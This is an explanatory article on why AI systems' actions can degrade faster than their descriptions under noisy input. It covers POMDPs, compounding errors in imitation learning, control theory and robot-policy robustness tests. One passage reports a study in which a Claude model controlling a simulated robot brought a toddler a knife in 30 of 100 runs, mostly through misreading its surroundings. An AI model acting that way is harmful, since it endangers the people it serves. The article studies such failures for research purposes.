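# Why AI decisions can degrade faster than descriptions when inputs are noisy

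## What exactly is being compared?

Robots, driving systems, software agents and medical models all have to act on incomplete or damaged input, such as a dark camera image, a missing sensor reading or a patient record that lacks a test. The system has to work out what is true and then choose what to do. People often suspect that noise harms decisions sooner, or more severely, than descriptions, so that a system can still describe a scene correctly after it has stopped acting well in it. Testing this requires defining what counts as a description and what counts as a decision, and working out which scores can be compared.

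Suppose a household robot is clearing a table in dim light. Its owner asks what is in front of it, and it correctly answers "a glass near the table edge". It then reaches for the plate beside the glass and knocks the glass to the floor.

A robot can describe a glass correctly and still misjudge its position, because depth cameras, which measure the distance to each point in view, do badly on glass. *MIR-Depth* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes how reflections leave holes with no reading, and how refraction produces readings that belong to whatever is behind the glass. Outlining the glass in the colour image does not tell the robot which of those readings to trust. Networks that estimate the depth with help from the colour image can still be off by a few millimetres along a thin rim and by tens of centimetres inside a strongly refracting part. With an error of five centimetres, the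 description "a glass near the table edge" would still be correct, but an arm passing close to the glass might hit it.

### From the world to the outcome

The world is in some state, such as the glass standing four centimetres from the edge. Sensors turn that state into an observation, here a grainy image and a depth map with holes in it. From the observation and anything it remembers, the robot forms a belief, meaning its estimate of facts it cannot observe directly. It uses the belief to make a decision, which in this case is a path for the arm. In other systems, the decision might be a plan, a purchase order or a treatment recommendation. The motors carry out the decision, and the result is the outcome. The robot also uses the belief to produce the description, which puts part of the belief into words.

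Most noise enters at the observation, but some arrives later, as when a joint slips or someone moves the glass. Whether this later noise affects the score depends on what the tester measures. A tester can check the sentence against what is on the table, check the planned path before the arm moves, or record a success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task. A success rate counts failures caused by a slipping gripper as failures of the decision. In a closed loop, where each action changes what the system observes next, it also reflects errors that have grown over many steps.

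Belief is the hardest of these to measure, so researchers often use the model's description as a stand-in. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) tested this substitution. Four models answered benchmark questions directly from an image, then answered them again from a description they had written without seeing the question. Average accuracy was 0.1 to 3.4 points lower with the descriptions, depending on the model. So for questions like these, the description holds nearly everything the model could use. It probably holds much less of what a robot arm needs, because people rarely want captions to include clearances in centimetres.

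### Beliefs, policies and a tiger

The standard mathematical account of acting on uncertain input is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has hidden states, actions that change the state with some probability, observations that give imperfect evidence about the state, and a reward or penalty for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates the model with a robot in an office building whose corridors sometimes look like corners. A robot that reacted only to its latest image would do the same thing in every place that looked the same.

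So the robot keeps a belief b, a probability for every possible state, and updates it after each action a and observation o by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum on the right gives the probability of each state after the action, before the new observation is taken into account. The factor before it raises the probability of states that would make the observation likely and lowers the rest. Kaelbling and colleagues call the part of the agent that updates beliefs this way the state estimator, and the part that maps beliefs to actions the policy. An agent can have a good state estimator and a bad policy, or the reverse.

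A policy needs the probabilities in a belief as well as the most likely state, as the running example in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) shows. A tiger waits behind one of two doors and a treasure behind the other. Opening the treasure door scores +10, opening the tiger's door scores −100, and listening scores −1 and gives the tiger's true side 85% of the time. Suppose the agent initially considers both doors equally likely, listens once and hears the tiger on the left. Its best description is now "The tiger is on the left", which has an 85% chance of being right. But opening the right-hand door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average, which is worse than the −1 for listening again. If a second report agrees with the first, the probability that the tiger is on the left rises to about 97%, and opening the right-hand door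 is worth about +6.7 on average.

The AI gives the same description whether it is 85% or 97% confident, but the best decision is different in each case. A tester who grades only the description can't tell which it was.

### Two kinds of model

Much of the recent evidence comes from vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. A VLM can both describe a scene and write a plan, so testers can get both kinds of output from one system in the same format. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) uses the name only for systems that generate control commands directly, and excludes those that choose from a set of ready-made skills. The VLA π0, for instance, generates movements in chunks, at up to 50 steps a second.

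A robot's descriptions and movements often come from different models, even though most VLAs now start from a VLM. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 family (2026), a VLM talks with people and plans, then hands motor execution to a separate VLA (Hansen and Xu, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). If such a robot names the glass and then hits it, the VLM described the glass correctly, but the VLA may never have received that description. *Recursive Belief Vision Language Action Models* (2026) removes the language output from its VLM, so there is no description to score.

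Even within one network, descriptions and decisions may draw on different information. *VLM4VLA* (2026) concludes that the visual features a VLM learns are better suited to answering questions than to low-level control. Keeping those features fixed did not improve robot performance even when the researchers adapted the model on real-world images, so the difference between photographs and simulation cannot fully explain the mismatch.

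### What counts as noise

The simplest kind of noisy input is a damaged signal, such as blur, darkness, sensor noise, dead pixels, or a lost frame. Researchers call this damage corruption when nobody designed it to fool the system. For example, *DarkQA* (Park, Ha and colleagues, 2025) darkens indoor scenes by controlled amounts and finds that VLMs' answers get steadily less reliable as the scenes get darker.

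Missing or ambiguous information is a different problem, because a better camera may not help. A robot may get the same observation in several states and have no way to tell them apart (*Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, 2021). *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) builds such cases into a simulated supply chain that a language model has to manage. The count of ships passing through a canal is exact, but it shows the same sharp drop in a false alarm as in the first week of a real closure. A sound decision can therefore turn out badly, and a tester who marks it wrong is partly measuring luck.

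Other changes, such as a reworded instruction or an extra object on the table, should make no difference. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests robot policies with both, changing the verb in a command or adding irrelevant clutter. Some loss of performance is unavoidable if blur destroys information the decision needs, but a reworded command with the same meaning still contains that information, so any loss comes from the system.

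Benchmarks often mix degraded signals with missing ones. *RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses "physical visual stress" for plausible conditions that make evidence harder to get at without changing the meaning of the scene. Its examples include low light and transparent cups, which degrade the signal, and objects hidden behind other objects, where part of the signal is missing.

### Three claims that need different data

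"Its decisions are worse than its descriptions" can mean at least three things.

The claim that decisions degrade faster than descriptions may mean that decisions are worse even on undamaged input. Measuring this clean-input gap takes only two scores, one for descriptions and one for decisions. On the unaltered tasks in Fang and colleagues' suite, π0, further trained on robot demonstrations, brought its gripper close to the correct object in 99.0% of attempts but completed the task in 47.6%, a gap of 51 points. Coming close is a generous stand-in for a correct description, since a single moment within a small radius counts.

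A stronger claim is that noise lowers the accuracy of decisions more than the accuracy of descriptions. Testing this requires scoring both outputs on the same cases, with clean and noisy inputs, and comparing how far each score drops. Suppose noise lowers a system's description accuracy from 90% to 80% and its decision accuracy from 74% to 64%. The decisions are less accurate with both clean and noisy inputs, but noise lowers both scores by the same ten percentage points, so this example doesn't support the claim.

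*Which Source Wins?* (2026) uses a properly matched comparison, though it tests whether models rely less on an image or a text as it gets harder to read, not whether decisions degrade faster than descriptions. It compares clean inputs with light, moderate and heavy degradation while holding the examples, models, decoding procedure and scoring method fixed. Few tests of descriptions and decisions are this complete. Park and colleagues deliberately test only perception. Wu and colleagues do have matched pairs, on which the accuracy of the Qwen3.6 models falls from 64.3% to 40.1% under stress, but these figures pool different kinds of question. They break scores down by task only for stressed images, so their results don't show whether planning lost more accuracy than recognition. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) compares clean and degraded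 versions of the same images and finds that segmentation, the labelling of every pixel, degrades only moderately. However, it measures language errors on a separate VLM, so it compares different systems as well as different outputs.

The robot results of Fang and colleagues show that the first two claims do not always hold together. There was a gap between π0's approach rate and its success rate on clean inputs. When the researchers added distracting objects, the rate at which π0 approached the right object fell by 16.1 points and its success rate fell by 22.4, as expected from the claim about noise. When they added a negation to the instruction, such as "not the carrot", the approach rate fell slightly more than the success rate, by 27.1 points compared with 25.4. These are averages over groups of tasks, and the differences are not large. They also depend on the scale used, since success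 fell more in both cases as a proportion of its starting level.

The remaining claim is that decisions go wrong even when the belief is right. This is the knowing-doing gap, and it can occur without noisy inputs. In a simple example from *VideoGameBench* (2025), the model Llama 4 Maverick notes that the door in a video game is to the bottom-left, then repeatedly presses "down" without lining up with it.

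*VideoGameBench* records the model's stated belief and its button presses in the same log. Showing that decisions degrade faster than descriptions requires at least both outputs from the same case and some standard for which action the belief called for.

In Deb and Krishnan's study, agents write down each week what they think is going wrong in the supply chain and then place an order. The researchers grade the written belief and separately compare the agent's costs with those of a reference policy that uses the same observations. If the reference policy had access to the hidden state, the gap in costs would combine the effect of the agent's missing information with the effect of its failure to act on what it knew.

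A bad action alone is weak evidence for a knowing-doing gap. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) put Claude models in control of a simulated robot, and one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The same models behaved well in nearly all text versions of these situations. But the paper attributes much of the trouble to the models often failing to understand their surroundings, which means their beliefs were wrong before they chose an action.

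### Reading a paired test

When a test scores a description and a decision on every case, each case falls into one of four cells. The invented numbers below are for 100 scenes, each tested once with a clean image and once with a noisy one.

| Description | Decision | Clean image | Noisy image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 70 | 50 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 16 |

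When inputs are noisy, correct descriptions fall from 90 to 80 and correct decisions fall from 74 to 54, so decisions lose twice as many points.

The second row shows 30 noisy scenes that the system described correctly but still made the wrong decision about. Noise may not have caused all of these failures, since the system failed in the same way on 20 scenes when the images were clean. Suppose the tester compares each scene's clean and noisy results and finds that 18 of the 30 decisions were also wrong on the clean image. That leaves 12 failures that noise might explain, and some of those may be due to chance, because many systems give different answers on repeated runs of the same input. The tester would need to run the clean images repeatedly to find out how many.

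The cell also does not show which step failed. *VLAN* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) publishes a real table of this form for navigation, scoring whether a model names the obstacle correctly and whether its predicted route reaches the goal without a collision. For the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 23.3% of routes combined a correct name with a failed action. *VLAN* cautions that the model may have misjudged where the obstacle was, as in the example of the household robot and the glass, rather than failed at generating the action. The table does not separate clean from noisy inputs, so it cannot show the effect of noise. The opposite cell can also be large. Idefics3-8B misnamed the obstacle but still succeeded in 40.4% of cases, so a correct name was often unnecessary for the route.

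The cases a system describes correctly may also be harder to act on. In the supply-chain test, Claude Sonnet 5 ran out of stock in 34% of the disrupted weeks it had diagnosed correctly but only 19% of those it had missed. The other three models showed the same pattern. Deb and Krishnan attribute this partly to severity, because a disruption bad enough to notice can also empty the shelves.

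## Why might a decision be more fragile than a description, or less?

In theory, the same sensor error can make a decision wrong while leaving the description accurate, or do the opposite. The example of a braking car illustrates both cases.

### A car that must brake at 20 metres

Suppose a car must brake whenever a pedestrian is nearer than 20 m. Its distance estimates have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 m, and it brakes when the estimate is below 20 m. If a pedestrian is standing 19 m away, the car fails to brake when its estimate is more than 1 m too long. That is a third of a standard deviation, so it happens about 37% of the time. The car also reports the distance, and a tester accepts any report within 5 m of the truth. About 90% of these reports pass.

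Suppose instead that the pedestrian is 10 m away and the tester accepts only reports within 1 m of the true distance. The car then fails to brake only if its estimate is more than 10 m too long, which happens roughly once in 2,300 attempts, but only 26% of its reports pass.

The sensor is equally noisy at both distances, and the car always acts on the reported distance, so there is no knowing-doing gap. Only the decision's margin changes, which is the distance from the true state to the point where the right action changes. The margin is 1 m when the pedestrian is at 19 m, and 10 m when the pedestrian is at 10 m. The description has a tolerance, which is how far a report can be from the truth and still count as correct. Broadly, the decision fails first if its margin is smaller than the tolerance, and the description fails first if the tolerance is smaller. If they are equal, the description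 fails twice as often, because a report can be too long or too short, while only an overestimate stops the car from braking. The margin depends on the situation, but the tester picks the tolerance, so part of any measured difference comes from the scoring.

These figures are for one level of noise. The table adds a better sensor and a worse one.

| Pedestrian and output | 1 m error | 3 m error | 6 m error |
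|---|---|---|---|
| At 19 m, car brakes | 84% | 63% | 57% |
| At 19 m, report within 5 m | 100% | 90% | 60% |
| At 10 m, car brakes | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| At 10 m, report within 1 m | 68% | 26% | 13% |

With the pedestrian at 19 m, increasing the sensor error from 1 m to 3 m lowers the decision's accuracy by 21 points and the report's by 10. Increasing it from 3 m to 6 m lowers the decision's accuracy by only 6 more points and the report's by 31. The decision degrades first, but its accuracy then has little further to fall, since a coin toss would be right half the time. A tester who compared only the best sensor with the worst would see the report lose more (40 points against 28) and might conclude that descriptions are more fragile, while one who stopped at 3 m would conclude that decisions are.

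How fragile decisions look also depends on the mix of cases. If pedestrians are equally likely to be anywhere within 40 m, a 3 m error makes only about 6% of braking decisions wrong, because most pedestrians are too far from the 20 m line for the error to change the decision. Decisions will look more fragile on a benchmark with more borderline cases.

A better rule can also make the decision less fragile without improving the estimate. If the car brakes whenever its estimate is below 25 m, it fails to brake for the pedestrian at 19 m only about 2% of the time, but it brakes needlessly for a pedestrian at 22 m about 84% of the time, up from 25%. As in the tiger problem, a good policy accounts for how uncertain the estimate is. Some of the fragility at 19 m therefore comes from a rule that treats a noisy estimate as exact.

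### When every step has to be right

Many decisions are plans with several steps, and one bad step can ruin the whole plan. Suppose a plan has ten steps and each is right with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The whole plan is right with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. If noise lowers the accuracy of each step by 3 percentage points, to 0.95, the probability that the whole plan is right falls by 22 points, to 0.95¹⁰, or 60%.

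A description of ten objects, scored one mark per object, would lose only three points. But if the tester accepted it only when all ten names were right, it would lose the same 22. So the effect comes from requiring everything to be right, which is how testers usually score robot tasks but seldom how they score captions.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same formula, pᵗ for t steps, to relate a model's accuracy on one step to the length of task it can finish. By that formula, a model that gets 98% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of about 34 steps, while at 95% the task can be only about 13 steps long for the same chance. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that even at 99%, the chance of a perfect run drops below one half at 69 steps.

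The formula assumes that steps fail independently and that mistakes are never repaired. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents on long tasks, calls the formula a useful null model that experiments have not confirmed as a law. Some results are worse than it predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) ran ten models through 23,392 episodes of varying length. Qwen3 30B finished 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts the fourth power of that rate, or 33%, but the model finished 22.2%. The paper suggests that an agent that has made one mistake tends to persist in it. The average over all ten models fits that explanation less well. It fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, a smaller drop than the formula's prediction of 34%.

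Agents' accuracy can also fall during a run. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after a first error. The later steps may have been harder, however. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment that avoids this problem. Researchers gave a model the knowledge and plan it needed, then put wrong answers into its history, and its accuracy on later steps fell.

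### Why mistakes can multiply in a closed loop

In a closed loop, one mistake can lead to others. The best-known analysis of this is about imitation learning, where engineers record an expert doing a task and train a policy to copy the expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to predict the expert's action from each recorded observation.

Suppose the cloned policy makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations the expert meets, and a task has T steps. If mistakes didn't affect later situations, the policy would make εT of them per run on average. But a wrong turn of the wheel might leave a car near the kerb, where the expert never drove, so the recordings don't show what to do there. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting loss can grow in proportion to εT².

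If ε = 0.001 and T = 50, then εT is 0.05, or one mistake in every 20 runs, while εT² is 2.5 mistakes in every run. The square appears if the policy gets every later step wrong after its first mistake. It has about T chances to make that first mistake, and on average about T/2 steps remain afterwards, so the expected number of wrong steps is about ε × T × T/2, or 1.25. The bound is twice that, but both grow with the square of T.

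Errors can also grow this way in a program that doesn't control a robot. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the item before. It always receives the correct previous item in training but receives its own last answer in use, so one mistake carries forward until another happens to cancel it. With the same ε and T, their formula gives about 1.2 wrong answers per sequence. Errors can also compound in descriptions when a model writes a long caption one word at a time, because it builds on its own earlier output, but this can't happen with a one-word label.

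If noise doubles ε to 0.002, a system that labels 50 separate images makes 0.05 more mistakes on average, while the bound for the cloned policy rises by 2.5. Both the average and the bound have doubled, so whether the decisions have degraded "faster" depends on whether the tester counts extra mistakes or compares ratios.

Growth with the square of T is a worst case, and Ross and colleagues show when to expect slower growth. Let u be the most that one mistake could add to the total cost if the expert took over right afterwards. If the policy makes mistakes at rate ε in the situations its own actions lead to, the extra cost is at most uεT. With u = 3 and the figures above, this bound is 0.15. Their training method, DAgger, aims for this bound by running the policy, asking the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, and retraining on the answers. On a wide road u may be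 small, but on a cliff edge it can be as large as T, and the bound then grows with the square of T again.

Even without an expert to consult during training, a policy's shortfall relative to the expert need not grow with the square of the task's length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, train policies with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. Their bound on the shortfall grows only in proportion to the task's length if the expert is deterministic, a single policy covers every step, and the set of policies under consideration includes the expert's own. They also tested the method on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, scaling rewards so that longer tasks were not worth more, and the shortfall did not grow with the task's length.

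### Small deviations in continuous actions

Steering angles and motor torques vary continuously, so a policy can get close to the expert's value but almost never match it. A tester therefore learns very little from counting mistakes, and more from measuring how small deviations grow. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that in some tasks these deviations grow exponentially. Up to a ceiling, their lower bound on the error in use is proportional to the training error times 1.05ᴴ, where H is the number of steps. This factor is about 11 after 50 steps and about 130 after 100.

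The surprising part is that this can happen in stable systems, where the effects of a disturbance die away on their own. The cause is missing information. In a simplified version of their argument, a system multiplies any deviation x by either +1.1 or −1.1 at each step, and the policy adds a correction. The expert knows the sign. The learner doesn't, and recordings of an expert who never goes off course don't reveal it. A correction of −1.1x removes the deviation completely if the sign is positive. If the sign is negative, the same correction turns x into −2.2x. Whatever fixed multiple of x the policy applies, the deviation grows by at least 10% a step for one of the two signs. (This toy system is unstable if left alone. The full proof uses a pair of stable systems, and it is the attempt to copy the expert that destabilises one of them.)

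The result applies when the learner does not know how the system responds to its actions and cannot practise or question the expert. The learner's policy must also be simple, meaning that it varies smoothly with the current state, ignores the past, and has the same randomness in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues show that relaxing any one of these restrictions on the policy avoids the failure in their example. Ordinary behaviour cloning also works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough to include small deviations and the expert's corrections of them. But if the system may be unstable without control, they prove that the error of any policy learned only from demonstrations grows exponentially in the worst case, this time at a rate of 2ᴴ.

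They also trained policies on their stable example. As training went on, the policy's error in matching the expert's single actions on held-out data fell, but the policy performed worse when it was run.

Foster and colleagues' walking-robot test also used continuous actions, but performance did not worsen as runs got longer. The exponential bound shows that disastrous failure is possible under its conditions, but not how often real tasks meet those conditions.

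### The best estimator and the best controller

An older result shows that controllers can be fragile even when engineers calculate them exactly, without learning. It concerns linear systems with Gaussian noise and a penalty that grows with the square of each deviation. The optimal controller has two parts. A Kalman filter computes the best estimate of the state from noisy measurements, and a regulator multiplies that estimate by fixed numbers to produce a command. These parts correspond to the state estimator and the policy in a POMDP.

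When the regulator receives the exact state, it has a guaranteed safety margin: the system stays stable even if the real motor is half as strong as the designer assumed, or any amount stronger. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no such margin is guaranteed when the regulator has to rely on the filter's estimate.

Doyle proved this with one small system that has two state variables. Suppose the real motor is m times as strong as the filter assumes. One condition for stability is

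1 + (1 − m)df > 0

where d grows with the amount of random disturbance the designer assumes, and f grows with the importance the designer gives to keeping the state on target. So m must stay below 1 + 1/(df). With both settings at 1, df is about 18, and a motor 6% too strong makes the system unstable. According to *doyle counterexample*, a set of calculations for the same system, it also becomes unstable if the motor is about 8% too weak. With the disturbance setting at a trillion, the upper limit on m is about 1.0000002.

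An optimal estimator combined with an optimal policy can therefore make a very fragile system. This only indirectly supports the idea that noise harms decisions more than descriptions, because the fault in Doyle's example is a motor of the wrong strength, not a noisier measurement. The filter also uses the wrong motor strength to predict the effect of each command, so once the system becomes unstable, the filter's description of the state is wrong too. The lack of a guarantee doesn't make every such controller fragile, and *doyle counterexample* includes a variant of the design that recovers nearly all of the lost margin.

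### Different beliefs, same action

There are equally good reasons to expect decisions to be sturdier than descriptions, since the same action can be best under many different beliefs. In the tiger problem, judging by the immediate reward, opening the right-hand door is worth more than listening again whenever the chance that the tiger is on the left is above 90%. After two matching reports that the tiger is on the left, the correct probability is 97%. An agent that miscalculated it as 92% would misreport its confidence but still open the same door.

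Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (1996) argue in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* that errors in a model generally harm the accuracy of a diagnosis more than the quality of the decision. Their evidence comes from belief networks for liver and bile diseases, with up to 245 nodes. These networks store the probability of each symptom given each disease and combine those numbers by Bayes' rule. The researchers made 273 versions, nearly all with random noise in one kind of stored probability, and ran 291,200 test diagnoses. The noise was strong enough to push most of the affected probabilities close to 0 or 1, yet the probability that the networks gave to the true diagnosis fell only modestly on average.

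The researchers infer that decisions would hold up at least as well as the diagnoses did, but they did not test any decisions. They also added the noise to the network's medical knowledge and left the patient's findings intact, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of a blurred scan or a missing test.

The diagnostic score can also stay the same while decisions get worse, as one of the paper's own examples shows. Two systems assess patients whose true chance of having a disease is 70%. System A always outputs 70%. System B outputs 100% half the time and 40% the other half, at random. Both get the same score, 0.56, because their outputs have the same average. Suppose doctors should treat anyone whose chance of disease is above 50%. Following system A, they treat everyone, which is right for 70% of patients. Following system B, they treat a random half, which is right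 for only 50%. If the threshold were 30% instead, doctors would treat everyone under either system, and the noise would do no harm.

Diagnoses look much more fragile under a different scoring rule, which counts a diagnosis as correct only if the true disease ranks first. Ng and Abramson (1990) used this rule in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* to test an early expert system for lymph node diseases on 60 cases. The original system got 98.3% right. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to its conditional probabilities reduced this to 90.0%, and a standard deviation of 0.25 reduced it to 36.7%.

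The type of noise probably explains part of the contrast with the liver networks. Adding 0.005 to a probability of 0.001 makes it six times as large, and Henrion and colleagues chose a kind of noise that avoids this distortion. The scoring also matters because naming the top-ranked disease is itself a choice between options, so noise can flip it when two diseases are nearly tied, just as it can flip a close treatment decision.

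Ng and Abramson also say that most decision problems have a "flat maximum", a point beyond which small changes to the inputs hardly affect the result. For example, if two easily confused diseases are treated with the same drug, mistaking one for the other would make the diagnosis wrong but would not change the treatment. Ng and Abramson did not measure treatment decisions either, so neither study directly compares a diagnosis with the decision that follows from it.

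### When small errors cost very little

Even when an error changes the decision, it may do little harm. Suppose a system must answer yes when the probability of some event is above 50%, and its estimate of that probability is never off by more than δ. It can choose wrongly only when the true probability is within δ of 50%. The two answers are then nearly tied, so the wrong one raises the chance of error by at most 2δ. If the share of such cases is also proportional to δ, the average loss is proportional to δ², so halving δ cuts the loss to a quarter.

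Audibert and Tsybakov study this situation in general in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers under the margin condition*. The losses from near-ties are at most proportional to δ^(1+α), where a larger α means fewer cases lie close to the boundary. They prove that when such cases are rare enough, decisions based on estimated probabilities can improve faster than 1/n as the number of training examples n grows.

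Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, find something similar for choices among many options, such as picking a delivery route from predicted travel times. The simple approach is to train a model to predict well and then choose the option it predicts is best. They prove that this approach's loss shrinks faster with more data than that of methods that train directly for good decisions, because no particular problem has arbitrarily bad near-ties between options.

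All of this assumes that a wrong choice does little harm when the options are nearly tied, which may not hold in the braking example. If the harm from a wrong choice were proportional to the pedestrian's distance from the 20 m line, then tripling the sensor error from 1 m to 3 m would multiply the average harm by nine, from a very low starting point. But if failing to brake at 19 m means hitting someone, the harm is large right up to the line. The average harm then grows roughly in proportion to the sensor error, and even a small error does real harm.

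*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proves a similar squared result for continuous control. In certainty equivalence, an engineer fits a linear model to measurements of a system and designs the controller as if the model were exact. If the model is off by ε, the extra cost of control is at most a constant times ε². With N measurements, ε typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the extra cost shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The result holds whether the controller knows the state exactly or has to estimate it from noisy measurements.

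The square appears because a cost curve is flat at its lowest point. Suppose a controller has one adjustable number k, and its cost is (k − 2)², so the best setting is 2. A setting of 2.1 is off by 0.1 but has a cost of only 0.01, and a setting of 2.2 has a cost of 0.04. A description that reported the best setting as 2.1 would be wrong by the full 0.1. Squaring makes large errors larger, so a setting of 5, which is off by 3, gives a cost of 9.

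The guarantee also applies only when ε is small enough, because a controller designed for a model with larger errors can destabilise the real system. Mania and colleagues compare their result with an earlier design by Dean and colleagues that allows for errors in the model. That design's performance loss is proportional to ε, so it does worse than theirs when the model is very good, but it remains safe with a much poorer one.

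Doyle's result also concerns optimal control from noisy measurements, but it is compatible with this one. Mania and colleagues point out that their limit on ε depends on the system, whereas Doyle was looking for a safety margin that every system would share. In his example, the acceptable error in motor strength can be as small as two parts in ten million. The loss from a slightly wrong model is tiny within the limit, but beyond it the system may become unstable and the loss has no bound. A test of only small errors would therefore make the controller look far more robust than its description of the system.

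### What feedback can correct

Closed loops also give decisions an advantage over one-off descriptions, because the system can look again and adjust. The car that missed the pedestrian at 19 m will soon be closer, and at 16 m the chance that a fresh estimate is still above 20 m is only 9%. The car will then probably brake, though perhaps too late. Looking again helps much less if fog makes every estimate too long by the same amount.

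The effect of repeated small errors depends on whether later steps shrink, preserve or amplify them. Suppose a car drifts sideways by a random 1 cm or so at each step. If each step also removes a fifth of the existing deviation, the typical deviation settles at about 1.7 cm, however long the drive is. With the same random drift but no correction, it reaches about 7 cm after 50 steps. If the existing deviation instead grows by 5% a step, the same drift produces a typical deviation of about 36 cm after 50 steps.

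Robot policies do not reliably correct their own errors. Many policies plan a short series of actions, called a chunk, and carry it out before planning again. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added a small error to a simulated robot's action and measured whether its effect grew or shrank when the robot finished the chunk and when it replanned straight after the error. Neither approach consistently shrank the error, and replanning rarely turned clear growth into clear shrinkage.

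Reacting to the latest observation can even worsen a policy's performance. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, note that policies that carry out actions in chunks generally do better than those that choose a new action at every step. On 90 simulated tasks, they found that a policy could match or beat chunking by choosing each action from an observation several steps old. They attribute the benefit partly to reduced compounding of errors and partly to human demonstrators' actions being easier to predict from slightly earlier observations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives a theoretical explanation for the reduced compounding. If a system is stable on its own, long enough chunks let it settle between decisions, and the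 total error no longer grows exponentially with the length of the task.

Feedback also has to show that something is wrong. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test of language-model agents in a survival game, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, often after much trial and error. They struggled more with steps that no error message prompted them to take. Noisy input seldom comes with an error message, since a distance misread as 23 m looks like any other distance.

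### Conditions that favour each direction

Noise should degrade decisions more than descriptions when it is large compared with the decision's margin but small compared with the description's tolerance. For example, a small error in locating a glass could make a robot hit the rim as it reaches past, but would probably not affect a test that only asks it to name the glass. The gap widens in long tasks where one bad step means failure, and when mistakes take a system into situations its training did not cover. Wrong choices near the decision threshold must also have serious consequences, since otherwise most of the extra errors will do little harm.

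Noise should hurt descriptions more than decisions when one action is clearly best across a wide range of beliefs and the description must give an exact name or number. A doctor who would order the same scan for any of five conditions doesn't need to know which one the patient has. Noise should also hurt descriptions more when a system can notice and undo a bad action before the final score but can't revise its first description.

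Changing only the amount of noise can reverse the result, as it did for the pedestrian at 19 m. A convincing experiment would therefore test several noise levels and report how close its cases were to the point where the right action changes.

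## What happens to robot policies when their camera images are degraded?

Robot arms are a good test for fragile decisions because they often have to complete many steps in a closed loop with little margin for error. Several research groups have degraded the images that VLAs receive and measured how often the robots still finished their tasks. The effect ranges from almost no loss in performance to total failure, depending on the policy and the type and strength of the damage.

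### From pixels to movements

A VLA receives images, an instruction and often the current position of the robot's joints. An image encoder turns each image into lists of numbers, and a VLM processes these together with the instruction. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how models differ in turning the result into movement. OpenVLA divides each dimension of a movement into 256 intervals and picks one interval at a time, much as a language model picks its next word. π0 has a smaller network, called the action expert, that uses the VLM's results to output continuous values.

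The action expert starts from random numbers and shifts them step by step towards a sensible movement, a method called flow matching. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, set out the mathematics. If A⁰ is a set of random numbers and A¹ is a movement from a human demonstration, training uses blends of the two:

blend = τA¹ + (1 − τ)A⁰, with τ between 0 and 1

The network receives the blend, the images and the instruction, and learns to predict the direction from A⁰ to A¹. Suppose one value in the demonstrated movement is 0.1 and the random starting value is 0.9. Halfway along, the blend is 0.5 and the correct direction is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. In use there is no demonstration, so the network must predict the direction from its inputs, and a damaged image can make that prediction wrong.

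π0.5, a successor to π0, also works like this. It outputs a chunk of movements, and each step in the chunk consists of seven numbers that move, turn, and open or close the gripper.

Most of the tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, divided into four suites of ten. One suite has instructions such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". The hardest suite, LIBERO-10, has multi-part tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer and then closing the drawer. A program checks whether the robot has reached the goal and gives no partial credit, so a robot that picks up the ketchup and drops it beside the basket gets the same score as one that never moves.

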